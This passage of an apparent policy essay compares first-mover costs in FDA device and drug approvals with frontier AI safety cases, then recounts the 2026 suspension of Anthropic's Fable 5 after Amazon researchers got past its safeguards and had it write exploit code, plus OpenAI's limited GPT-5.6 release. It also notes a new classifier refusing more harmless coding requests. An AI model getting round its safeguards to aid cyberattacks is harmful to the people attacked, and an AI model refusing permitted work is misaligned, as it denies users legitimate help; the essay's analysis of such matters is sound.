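Cedar and Elm wait only because a copy is much cheaper than an original. Hausmann and Rodrik give reasons to doubt that copying is always so easy. When the Korean company Hyundai opened its first shipyard in the early 1970s, it used a Scottish firm's designs and followed its method of building a ship in two halves. The workers could never get the halves to fit, because the blueprints didn't capture all the skill involved.

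That kind of knowledge often spreads when people change jobs. Daewoo, another Korean company, trained 130 workers for Desh, a garment maker in Bangladesh, and 115 of them later left to set up their own firms. AI developers that hire each other's safety staff could learn much that a published case leaves out.

Billette de Villemeur and colleagues contrast ordinary drugs, which a competitor can copy cheaply once the patent no longer applies, with vaccines. To copy a vaccine, a company must work out production details that it can't infer from the finished product, then run its own clinical trials. A safety case resembles both, since a rival can reuse the argument but not most of the evidence. The example is about right if most of the 30 million dollars went on the argument. If most of it went on tests that every developer must repeat, going second saves little and the waiting should be short.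 Redactions also make copying more expensive, but every developer then pays to solve the same problems.

### Unknown costs and dangerous products

Cedar and Elm know exactly what a first case will cost, but NuScale did not. How uncertainty affects waiting depends on what each company knows. If each knows its own costs but not its rival's, waiting is useful in one way, because the company with the lowest costs goes first. Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff showed this for individual volunteers in 1984, as Bilodeau and Slivinski recount.

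When the reviewer has not said what it wants, nobody knows what going first will cost, and a company has more reason to wait because it can find out by watching its rival. Suppose the first case has a one-in-ten chance of refusal, a refusal would cost $50 million, and a follower could learn enough from it to avoid one itself. Going first then costs $5 million more on average than before, which raises the advantage of going second to $20 million and the average wait to almost seven months.

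Economists who study these games usually treat delay as a loss. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the best outcome never involves waiting, and Billette de Villemeur and colleagues count an earlier product as a benefit. That makes sense for most products, but a frontier AI model might injure people who never bought it. Suppose each month of sales by Cedar and Elm gives their customers 4 million dollars of benefit beyond what they pay, and does 10 million dollars of expected harm to other people. A five-month stand-off then spares the public a net loss of 30 million dollars. The companies lose 15 million, so society gains 15 million overall.

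Even so, a stand-off is a poor safety measure. If a product does more harm than good, the reviewer should refuse it or demand changes, but a stand-off only delays it. The companies may also do nothing useful while they wait, because each hopes to copy the other's work. Where they are allowed to sell without a safety case, waiting doesn't keep the product off the market, and people face any danger it poses for longer before anyone has to argue that it is safe. A payment to speed up the first case would be safer if the developer received it only after the reviewer accepted the case, so that a weak submission earned nothing.

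### Reasons to go first anyway

In the example, the only reward for going first is a head start. Woolley and MacGregor (2022), in *Science, technology, and innovation policy timing and nanotechnology entrepreneurship and innovation*, list several other rewards, which they take from research on firms and apply to governments. A pioneer can build a reputation, attract skilled people, and help set the standards others have to follow. They also list disadvantages, such as educating competitors and giving them a template.

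In a study of 71 countries, those that began funding nanotechnology later had a smaller share of the world's firms, patents and publications in the field, but those with large programmes after the technology had become established had a larger share. Countries that start early may differ from the rest in other ways, and a national research programme is very different from a safety case. The study is more useful for identifying possible motives than for measuring their strength.

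An extra benefit worth 15 million dollars to the first submitter alone would end the waiting between Cedar and Elm. Influence over the rules could be worth that much. If the reviewer came to expect Cedar's tests from everyone, Cedar could reuse its equipment and procedures while Elm had to change its methods. Cedar would gain even if its tests were no better than Elm's.

Elm might then prefer to pay for the first case than accept Cedar's version. Bilodeau and Slivinski give an academic equivalent, a professor who volunteers to chair the department just to stop a particular colleague from doing it. They point out that the game is no longer a war of attrition once people feel that way. Two developers that each dislike the other's idea of a good safety case could both hurry to submit, even if writing the first one costs far more than copying it.

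## What drug and device approvals show about going first

The Cedar and Elm example assumed that going second is cheaper. Medical regulation is one of the few fields where researchers can check an assumption like this, because the FDA publishes application and approval dates. In these records, the first medical device of a given type usually spends longer under review than the next one, while the first drug for a disease gets through review slightly faster than later drugs.

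### Stern's 847 devices

Stern, whose thesis includes the account of Acorn above, studied 847 high-risk devices that companies submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2007 and that the agency eventually approved. They include pacemakers, stents and replacement heart valves. A company has to support its application with clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, so the application is a reasonable counterpart to a safety case. Stern left out devices that reach the market through a separate route, in which the company shows that its device is similar to an earlier one.

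The FDA sorts devices into product codes, narrow categories based on design and function. The 847 devices fall into 249 of them. Stern treated the first application in each code as the pioneer and compared pioneers with the first applications submitted after the FDA approved a pioneer. A company that applied before the approval could not have learned from the outcome.

Pioneers spent 7.2 months longer under review, which Stern reports as a 34 per cent increase. That percentage comes from a coefficient of 0.34 in a model of the logarithm of approval time, which corresponds to an increase of about 40 per cent. The estimate controls for the medical specialty, the year, the applicant, the applicant's number of previous approvals, and whether the FDA gave the device priority.

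Across all 847 devices, approval times fell by about 1 per cent with each later place in the queue, but this pattern disappeared when Stern removed the first device in each code. The second device took about as long as the fifth, while the first took 5.7 months longer, so the extra wait falls almost entirely on the company that goes first.

Stern's model adjusts for medical specialty but not for product code, so it compares pioneers in general with followers in the same specialty. This is less exact than matching each pioneer with its own follower, and the sample sizes imply that at least 80 pioneers had none. The definition of a follower also seems to allow the pioneer's own next model, in which case some of the time saved would come from what the company learned with its first device.

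The data also leave out devices that the FDA never approved. Outright refusals are very rare, according to Stern, but some companies start clinical trials and then never apply, so a list of approved products partly reflects which companies thought it worth applying. In Carpenter and Ting's model, from *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does and decides how much testing to do before it submits. When testing is short, the regulator's mistaken refusals fall mainly on small companies, and its mistaken approvals are more likely for large ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses.

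Finally, Stern measures time only from when the application arrives, and much of the work comes before that. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, looked at 27 devices that received priority review and found that the main clinical trial took a median of three years. A pioneer that guessed wrongly about what the FDA wanted and had to repeat a trial could lose far more than seven months, and Stern's figure would not include any of that time if the company repeated the trial before applying.

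### What seven months cost

Stern estimated the cost of the delay in two ways, and describes both as back-of-the-envelope calculations. One treats the money already spent on the device as capital that earns nothing during the extra months. It takes 94 million dollars as the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market and 11.5 per cent as the annual return that investors in biotechnology expect. With monthly compounding, the cost is

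94 × (1 + 0.115 ÷ 12)^7.2 − 94 ≈ 6.7 million dollars,

or about 7 per cent of the cost of development. The calculation assumes that the company has spent the whole 94 million before the extra months begin.

The 94 million comes from a survey of 204 companies by Makower and colleagues (2010), *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*. A systematic review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, notes that a device makers' association and venture capital groups paid for the survey, and that it was not peer reviewed. The companies attributed 75 million of the 94 million to activities related to FDA approval. They had a reason to overstate that number, so 6.7 million is best treated as a rough estimate.

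The other estimate concerns lost sales. Medtronic, the largest device company, earned 38 per cent of its 2013 revenue from products less than three years old. Stern reasoned that 7.2 months is a fifth of three years, so a pioneer loses a fifth of 38 per cent, or about 8 per cent of the device's lifetime revenue. This estimate is weaker than the capital estimate because it treats the share of a company's revenue that comes from new products as the share of a product's revenue that comes early in its life. It also counts delayed sales as lost, but the company loses them for good only if something better replaces the device on a date that the delay does not change.

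Neither estimate shows that a device company would do better to go second. A follower that waits for the pioneer's approval before applying has a shorter review but reaches the market later. In Stern's data, pioneers had the market to themselves for an average of 3.8 years, or 2.8 years for heart devices. The extra review time equals 16 to 21 per cent of that period. Many companies would accept a seven-month delay in return for three years without a competitor. In the waiting game, a head start that valuable could lead companies to compete to go first instead of waiting for each other.

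### Unfamiliar technology or unclear requirements

A first review might take longer for two reasons. The reviewer may not understand how the device works in the body, which Stern calls technological uncertainty. Or the reviewer may understand the device but not have decided which tests it should pass, how to judge the results, or what the application should contain. This second kind, content-and-format uncertainty, affects the reviewer as well as the company.

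The two usually occur together, but Stern separated them using a quirk of the FDA's filing system. The agency approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in the 1980s. From the late 1990s, it gave some new defibrillators their own product codes because of design changes, such as a second electrode in the heart. These devices were the first in their codes, but FDA reviewers had already been assessing defibrillators for more than a decade.

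Stern grouped heart devices into eight families of this kind, including stents, catheters and valves, and tested whether being first in a family added to the delay from being first in a code. The first device in a code still took 5.3 to 7.2 months longer, but being first in a family had no statistically significant effect, and the estimates were slightly negative.

With only eight families, though, at most eight devices were the first in their family. The margin of error on the main estimate runs from about 12 months faster to 10 months slower, so this test could miss a large effect from unfamiliar technology. The FDA may also have created a new code because the design change raised a real safety question. A second electrode in the heart is a small change compared with the first defibrillator, but a reviewer would still have to examine it. The result is good evidence that delays persist after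 reviewers know the basic technology, but much weaker evidence that unfamiliar technology doesn't matter.

### After the FDA published guidance

Stern's more direct evidence on unclear requirements comes from four guidance documents, covering nine product codes, in which the FDA set out what it expected in applications for particular heart devices. The table gives unadjusted average approval times.

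| Type of device | Date of guidance | Months to approval before | Months to approval after | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Other intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |

Drug-eluting stents are small metal tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug to stop it narrowing again. The first company applied to the FDA in 2002, but guidance for these stents didn't come out until 2008. By then, companies had submitted five stents without it, and the FDA had approved four.

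To allow for other differences, Stern matched each device with two similar heart devices for which the FDA had issued no guidance. In this comparison, approval took 6.1 months less after guidance, a reduction of about 40 per cent. Other versions of the analysis found reductions of 8 to 10 months. All of these estimates rest on 64 devices, only 15 of which came after the guidance.

Several other things could have caused some of the fall. The FDA was getting faster at reviewing high-risk devices generally, and told Congress that its average time to a decision fell from 427 days in the 2009 financial year to 276 in 2015. By its own account, its performance had steadily worsened from 2002 to 2010, so most of the earlier applications came in a bad period and the later ones arrived as it was ending. The agency was also under political pressure. An Associated Press investigation, published by WHYY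 as *U.S. goal to be 'first' on devices worries former regulators*, reports that Congress summoned the head of the device centre four times in 2011 and that lawmakers accused the agency of being too slow. Matching by year of submission should remove part of this trend, though it can't do so precisely with so few devices.

Stern's data collection may also exaggerate the fall. The main study ends with applications from 2007 to give slow reviews time to finish, but all four guidance documents came later. Among the most recent applications, the data would include a device that needed nine months but might miss one that needed three years, because it could still have been under review.

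For drug-eluting stents, even the date of the guidance is doubtful. FDA's *Coronary Drug-Eluting Stents* (March 2008) was a draft marked "Not for Implementation", and Cardiac Interventions Today reported that September that the final version was still to come. Companies can learn from a draft, though, and may start to follow it at once. Doctors were also worried in those years about blood clots forming in these stents, which could have slowed the earlier reviews.

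Guidance may also move work to an earlier stage without reducing it. The FDA's guidance on intravascular stents, *Non-Clinical Engineering Tests and Recommended Labeling*, describes the engineering tests that support an application. A company that reads it may run those tests before applying instead of waiting for the FDA to ask for them. The review becomes shorter, but the company may take just as long to get from design to market.

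The guidance result is also hard to use as an explanation for why pioneers wait. If unclear requirements caused the pioneer's delay, and only guidance made them clear, the second and third applicants should have been slow as well. In the full sample, the second device was no slower than the fifth, though there was usually no guidance. Perhaps the next company and the reviewer learn enough from an approved application to remove the pioneer's particular problem, and guidance then removes another part of the uncertainty that had delayed everyone. That would fit both results, but Stern's data can't show it.

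Stern's article version of the study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), gives the same estimates of 7.2 months and more than 7 per cent of development cost. Its abstract again links faster approval to guidance and reports little connection with technological novelty.

### Small companies and advisers with ties to rivals

If going first costs more, companies with little money should do it less often. Stern tested this for heart devices, counting a company as financially constrained if it was private, had annual revenue below 500 million dollars and did not belong to a larger group. Depending on how strictly Stern applied the definition, such companies made up 7 to 17 per cent of pioneers and 14 to 23 per cent of followers. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual level under any version of the definition. The 2017 article refers more cautiously to "small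 firms" and gives lack of money as one explanation consistent with the findings.

The comparison with drugs is more striking. Small companies made up 36 to 55 per cent of drug pioneers, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, which reports on a 2015 draft of the article. Drug and device companies differ in many other ways, including how they raise money and how strong their patents are, so the approval process may explain only some of the difference.

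Stern also looked at the outside experts who vote on whether the FDA should approve a product. Some had financial ties to the company applying and some to its competitors. In 62 device meetings with split votes, advisers with ties to a competitor were about 21 percentage points more likely than others to vote in favour. Advisers with ties to the applicant voted much like everyone else. In drug meetings, financial ties made no detectable difference.

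Stern suggests that the advisers might be "paving the way". If the first approval makes the next one easier, a company planning a similar device gains when its rival gets through. The information spillover would then affect the review itself, as advisers with ties to a follower helped the pioneer set the precedent. But the direct test of this idea is inconclusive. Stern could work out the order of entry for only about half of the votes, and found no clear sign that these advisers favoured the first device in a category more than later ones. Fewer than 7 per cent of device panel members had ties to a competitor. Some people may simply be enthusiastic about medical technology, and so both work for device companies and vote for new devices.

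### Why the first drug is not slower

Stern found the opposite pattern for 693 new drugs over the same years. Approval took about 2 per cent longer with each later place in the queue for a given disease. The first drug for a disease took an average of 19.3 months to be approved, compared with 23.5 months for all drugs.

Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, had already found a small advantage of this kind, which Stern puts at just over a week between first and second place. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that companies already in a market may have influence over the regulator, or that the regulator may be responding to patients, who press hardest for a drug when they have no treatment. In their model, early drugs can keep this advantage even when later ones are better. Stern also cites David Dranove and David Meltzer (1994), who found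 that more important drugs moved through development and approval faster.

Stern's own model can account for both patterns. Approval time is the sum of two parts:

approval time = ordinary review time + D,

where D is an extra delay that applies only to the earliest products, because the regulator is unsure how to judge them. The ordinary review time is shorter for early products, since the regulator wants patients to have a first treatment quickly. If D is small, the first product gets through sooner. If D is large, it gets through later.

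D should be small for drugs. Nearly all of them go through the same sequence of clinical trials, and the rules specify what each part of the application must contain. The first drug for a disease is therefore a new product supported by a familiar kind of argument. Devices are much more varied. Even the way a surgeon implants a device may be new, and the FDA allows several kinds of clinical study without saying in advance which it will accept. A device pioneer is therefore more likely to have to design the argument too, which makes it closer to a first submitter in the first section's sense.

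The drug advantage also follows a different pattern from the device penalty. It hardly changes when Stern excludes the earliest drugs, so the fourth drug for a disease still has an advantage over the seventh. This looks more like a regulator losing interest as treatments accumulate than a reward for going first.

### Devices approved from 2001 to 2018

A later study of high-risk therapeutic devices found no significant difference in review time between the first device of a type and the second or third. The study covered 97 types that the FDA first approved between 2001 and 2018, and compared review times for the 40 types that had a competing device from another manufacturer by February 2022.

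The later study did not adjust for expedited review, which the FDA gave to 45 per cent of the first devices and 12 per cent of the later ones. If expedited reviews are faster, a pioneer that would otherwise have waited longer could end up waiting about as long as its followers. Stern's estimate does adjust for expedited review, so it compares pioneers with followers that received the same treatment. The later study is closer to what companies experienced. Both could be right, and together they would suggest that a regulator can offset much of the delay from going first by giving new products more attention.

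The later study covers only 40 device types, so finding no significant difference does not rule out a gap of several months. It leaves out types that never attracted a competitor, and it counts the second device approved, whenever the company applied. A quarter of these second devices won approval within six months of the first, so many were probably under review at the same time as the pioneer and could not have copied its finished application. Overlapping reviews can't fully explain why the study found no significant difference, because Stern's full sample includes them too and still shows a delay for the first device.

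The extra delay for pioneers may also have shrunk. Most of the period Stern studied came before the general improvement in review times, and the FDA had regulated devices only since 1976. After decades of working out how to assess new devices, the agency may decide more quickly what to ask about the next one. So although 7.2 months is a fair estimate for devices submitted from 1977 to 2007, given equal priority, it is a poor guide to how long a pioneer would wait now.

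### Do longer first reviews make products safer?

Stern does not weigh speed against safety. If the extra months help reviewers find dangerous faults, the pioneer bears a delay that the public needs, and a faster review would do more harm than good.

Some evidence links longer reviews to safer devices. *Longer Review Times Associated With Fewer Adverse Events for High-Risk Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) describes a study in which devices with longer reviews later had fewer reports of harm, and those reports were less likely to involve serious injury or death. An earlier abstract of the research, *Association between Regulatory Review Times and Adverse Event Reports* (2016), reports a sample of 106 heart devices approved from 2000 to 2009. This kind of comparison can't establish that the longer reviews themselves prevented harm. The FDA may have hurried the devices that doctors most wanted,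 and popular devices generate more reports because more patients have them.

Research on how much testing to require also gives some support to strict review. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared American and European device rules to estimate the value of testing. They concluded that the stricter American requirements produced valuable information, that American policy was about as good as any in their model, and that Europe would gain from more testing. In line with this, TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports more alerts and recalls among devices that reached Europe first.

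Other work suggests that regulators can remove some requirements without much harm. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* studied types of device that the FDA moved from its high-risk class to a class with lighter requirements. Patenting rose sharply, most of all among smaller and less experienced companies, and severe adverse events did not increase. The FDA presumably chose devices it already understood well, so the result is weak evidence about a device nobody has reviewed before. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) describes a study of a programme in which senior regulators advise the makers of promising drugs throughout development. The programme brought drugs to market sooner while maintaining safety standards, but a drug needs early evidence of a substantial improvement over existing treatments to qualify.

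None of these studies separates the time reviewers spend examining evidence, which could plausibly protect patients, from the time they spend waiting for a company to send it in another form, which mostly wouldn't. If Stern is right that unclear requirements cause much of the pioneer's delay, a good part of the 7.2 months may be this kind of waiting. But the two are hard to separate even in principle, because a reviewer who doesn't yet know what to ask may discover the right question only during a long exchange.

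### From devices to AI models

Frontier AI safety cases are more like device applications than drug applications. Models differ in what they can do and how people use them, and developers have no equivalent of the standard sequence of drug trials. A first AI submitter should therefore expect a penalty, partly because requirements are unclear. Medical software is a closer comparison than heart valves, and *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies Stern's two kinds of uncertainty to medical software. The paper identifies a lack of knowledge as an obstacle to entering the European market, especially for start-ups, and treats the lack of guidance as a separate problem.

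Stern's finding on technology is the least likely to carry over to AI. FDA reviewers knew how defibrillators worked before they saw the one with a second electrode. Reliable methods of assurance are still missing for AI systems with dangerous abilities, so reviewers would have trouble with more than content and format. Officials also can't write useful guidance if they don't know which evidence would be convincing. The FDA issued its stent guidance six years after the first application, when it had several approved products to draw on.

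The 7.2-month delay has no direct equivalent in AI, because the FDA can keep a device off the market until it is satisfied, and no reviewer has that general power over frontier models. If a government did require approval before release, the delay would matter in proportion to the developer's lead. Device pioneers lost time to extra review equal to about a fifth of their period alone on the market. For an AI developer six months ahead of its nearest competitor, the same proportion would be five or six extra weeks of review.

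## How unclear requirements decide which firm goes first

Stern blames part of the device pioneer's delay on reviewers who have not settled what an application should contain. A frontier AI developer may also not know how safe its model has to be, or which official can stop it. This uncertainty makes going first easier for some companies than for others, and it can discourage the most careful ones.

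### Three gaps in a rule

Suppose a rule requires a model's safeguards to be "robust" but sets no numerical threshold. A rich developer can aim well above any level officials might expect. A developer that knows the officials can ask them informally what they would accept. The developer with the most advanced model can't point to a similar one that officials have accepted, but it may earn the most by launching, so it has a strong reason to try. A careful developer may read "robust" strictly, decide it can't honestly promise that, and hold back while a rival with a looser reading goes ahead.

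Sometimes the required level is clear but the evidence needed to show it is not. A developer with money can then run every test a reviewer might ask for, and one with contacts can find out which tests to skip. The most advanced developer often has the best tests of its own model, and a reviewer that has no tests of its own may adopt them. A small, careful company that, like Acorn, could not easily pay for a second trial may put off applying until it knows which one to run.

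Contacts matter most when nobody knows who decides or how. A chief executive who can phone a cabinet secretary may settle in an afternoon a question that takes another company weeks. A company with more money can keep staff in the capital to answer officials' questions. An advanced model attracts senior officials' attention, which may speed up a decision or lead to a refusal. A careful company that asks for permission gives officials a chance to refuse, while a bolder one launches and hopes nobody objects.

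Companies that face the same odds may also act differently because they have different amounts to lose. Suppose a new health app will earn its maker 100 million dollars if officials accept it. A refusal would cost a start-up 60 million dollars, but an established drug company 300 million, because it would also damage the company's other products. If p is the chance of refusal and L is the loss in millions, launching pays on average when

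100 × (1 − p) > L × p, or p < 100 ÷ (100 + L).

The start-up should launch if the chance of refusal is below 62.5 per cent, and the drug company only if it is below 25 per cent. At 40 per cent, the start-up goes first and the drug company stays out, even if the drug company's app would have been safer. Two start-ups with the same stakes may also estimate the chance of refusal differently. The one with the lower estimate is more likely to launch, and its estimate may be too low.

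### Who holds back in digital health

People who work in digital health describe something similar. For *Stuck in translation* (2023), Landers, Vayena and colleagues asked 46 senior people in Switzerland to build a shared online map of what helps and hinders innovation, which they did over more than 100 sessions between December 2020 and April 2021. About a fifth of the participants came from drug and device companies, and the rest included people from start-ups, investors, insurers and regulators.

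Participants said that strict approval processes had taught drug companies to put caution first. One project manager at a drug company blamed both the confusing rules and the company's own legal and compliance staff, who had little experience of digital products. Some participants thought this restraint made the field less responsible, because drug companies had stricter internal checks and, by staying out, left more of the work to start-ups.

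The head of one start-up still did not know which class of medical device its product belonged to. Other start-ups had recommended avoiding heavily regulated routes as far as possible. Some participants said that many innovators launch without first contacting a regulator.

This is evidence of what people in the industry believe. Most participants joined through personal referrals, and Landers and colleagues did not count the products that cautious companies had abandoned. Drug companies also had other reasons to hold back, including slow internal decisions and no good way to make money from digital products.

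European rules on medical software show how a company can avoid a review. Svempe (2024), in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software*, reviewed 34 papers on the subject. A manufacturer must first decide whether its software is a medical device, and then which risk class it falls into. Small companies might instead sell the software as a health and wellness product. The EU's Court of Justice has held that whether software counts as a medical device depends on the maker's intended purpose, so changing the description can take a product outside the rules.

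A company that follows the rules has to run a trial if its product is the first of its kind. Makers of lower-risk devices can sometimes rely on published evidence about an equivalent device, but a first-of-its-kind product has no equivalent. Followers can also have difficulty, because claiming equivalence for a device in the highest risk class requires a contract for continuing access to the other manufacturer's technical documents, which a competitor is unlikely to sign.

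Much of the cost Svempe describes comes from how demanding the rules are, regardless of how clear they are. A company that leaves Europe because it can't afford a trial may know that it needs one. The shortage of notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices in Europe, would also cause delays even if the rules were perfectly clear.

In Stern's data, companies short of money seemed to be less common among device pioneers than among followers, yet start-ups lead in digital health. One likely reason is that a company can't sell a heart valve until the regulator approves it, so it needs enough money to get through the review. An app maker can often change how it describes the app or launch without asking the regulator, so going first depends more on how much legal risk the company will accept. American AI developers seemed to be in a similar position to app makers in early June 2026.

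### The order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The White House had postponed an earlier signing over worries about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the proposed government review from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that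 nothing in this part authorizes a compulsory licence or clearance before release.

The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. A developer that launched before then had no finished procedure to follow. The threshold was classified, so a developer had to ask the government to find out whether its model was above it. The order also based the threshold on a model's capabilities and set no standard for a covered model's safeguards.

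### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations to defend their own systems.

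Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the testing before launch. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic warned at launch that people would find narrower jailbreaks, and it kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate them. This account of the tests comes only from Anthropic.

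Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning.

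The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. Officials told Axios that they spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. Another source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

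At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls. The company needed the government's approval before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The restriction covered many of its own employees, and it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that night. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

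The government said it worried that hostile users could get past the safeguards and use the model's hacking abilities. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that models already on the market could do the same. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall. It said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, also thought the government had overreacted. Her opinion is useful outside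 support, though Anthropic chose whom to show the report to.

All three gaps contributed to the dispute. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no known method can provide. Anthropic relied on thousands of hours of testing, but one report from a trusted company counted for more. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had permission. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and met no objection, whereas Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it had explicit approval. Without a formal procedure, it is hard to say how much either the lack of objection or explicit approval would have counted.

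Anthropic therefore became a first submitter only after it had launched, when it found that the Commerce Department could stop the model.

### Getting the models back

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 18 full days offline.

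To redeploy Fable 5 after its suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so the safety margin inconvenienced users before the suspension and did so more after it. The company gave no figure for the extra refusals.

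Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of their view, but if it is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had led another part of the same department to stop the model.

The company also committed to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other developers towards a shared voluntary standard. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, listed his own conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate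 on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if it failed to do so or circumstances changed.

Some of these costs will continue for years. Anthropic helps train its own reviewer by lending researchers and computers to the government, much as NuScale did by paying the NRC's hourly fees. Competitors will benefit if the reviewer becomes faster or asks better questions.

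Customers bore part of the disruption. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that could call the suspended models, redirect it, and check whether foreign employees had access. A company might have to do this even if all its own users were American.

Estimates of the damage to Anthropic are rough. The forecasting company FutureSearch ran a financial model before and after the government lifted the controls. Its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days ahead rose from about 627 billion dollars to about 720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near 1.1 trillion. The suspension therefore seems to have made a very bad outcome more likely without much changing the most likely one. After the controls were lifted, FutureSearch also moved its median forecast for Anthropic's stock-market listing from December to November.

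### GPT-5.6 goes second

When OpenAI was about to release its own new family of models, GPT-5.6, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to release them first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the offices asked because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos.

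| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 9 June, to the public | 26 June, to selected partners |
| Government action | Export controls three days after release | Request to limit the release before it began |
| Time lost | 18 full days offline | 13 days between limited and public release |
| Public access from | 1 July, after three days in June | 9 July |

During the preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol, the government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI accepted the limits but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

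CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the company had the government's "green light". A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and said that the government neither requires nor grants such permission and that companies alone decide when to release a model. Officials were still calling the process voluntary less than a month after the export controls, while OpenAI was waiting for their answer.

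OpenAI benefited from going second. It did not have to withdraw a product already in public use, so its customers did not suddenly need a replacement. From 12 June, it also knew that the government was prepared to stop a model at this level, which made a request for a limited release easier to accept.

The gain was smaller than the table might suggest. Fable 5 returned to general sale eight days before the public could use GPT-5.6, and it had already been on sale for three days in June. OpenAI also faced a 13-day delay, though this was easier to bear than 18 days offline because some customers could use the model throughout.

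There is also little sign that OpenAI saved money by copying Anthropic's evidence. OpenAI says that it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks, and that by 26 June it had spent several weeks testing and strengthening its safeguards. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's suspension. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's trouble, but it had not been waiting for Anthropic to go first.

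OpenAI learned from its own review. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during its talks with the U.S. and expected the next release to be "much smoother" (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He did not say what the changes were. Unless OpenAI publishes them, the next developer will have to find out for itself, while OpenAI can reuse what it learned.

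### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's main attempt to close one of the gaps is a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it has been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is several times more serious than the one below.

As Anthropic explains the draft, the rating depends on four scores:

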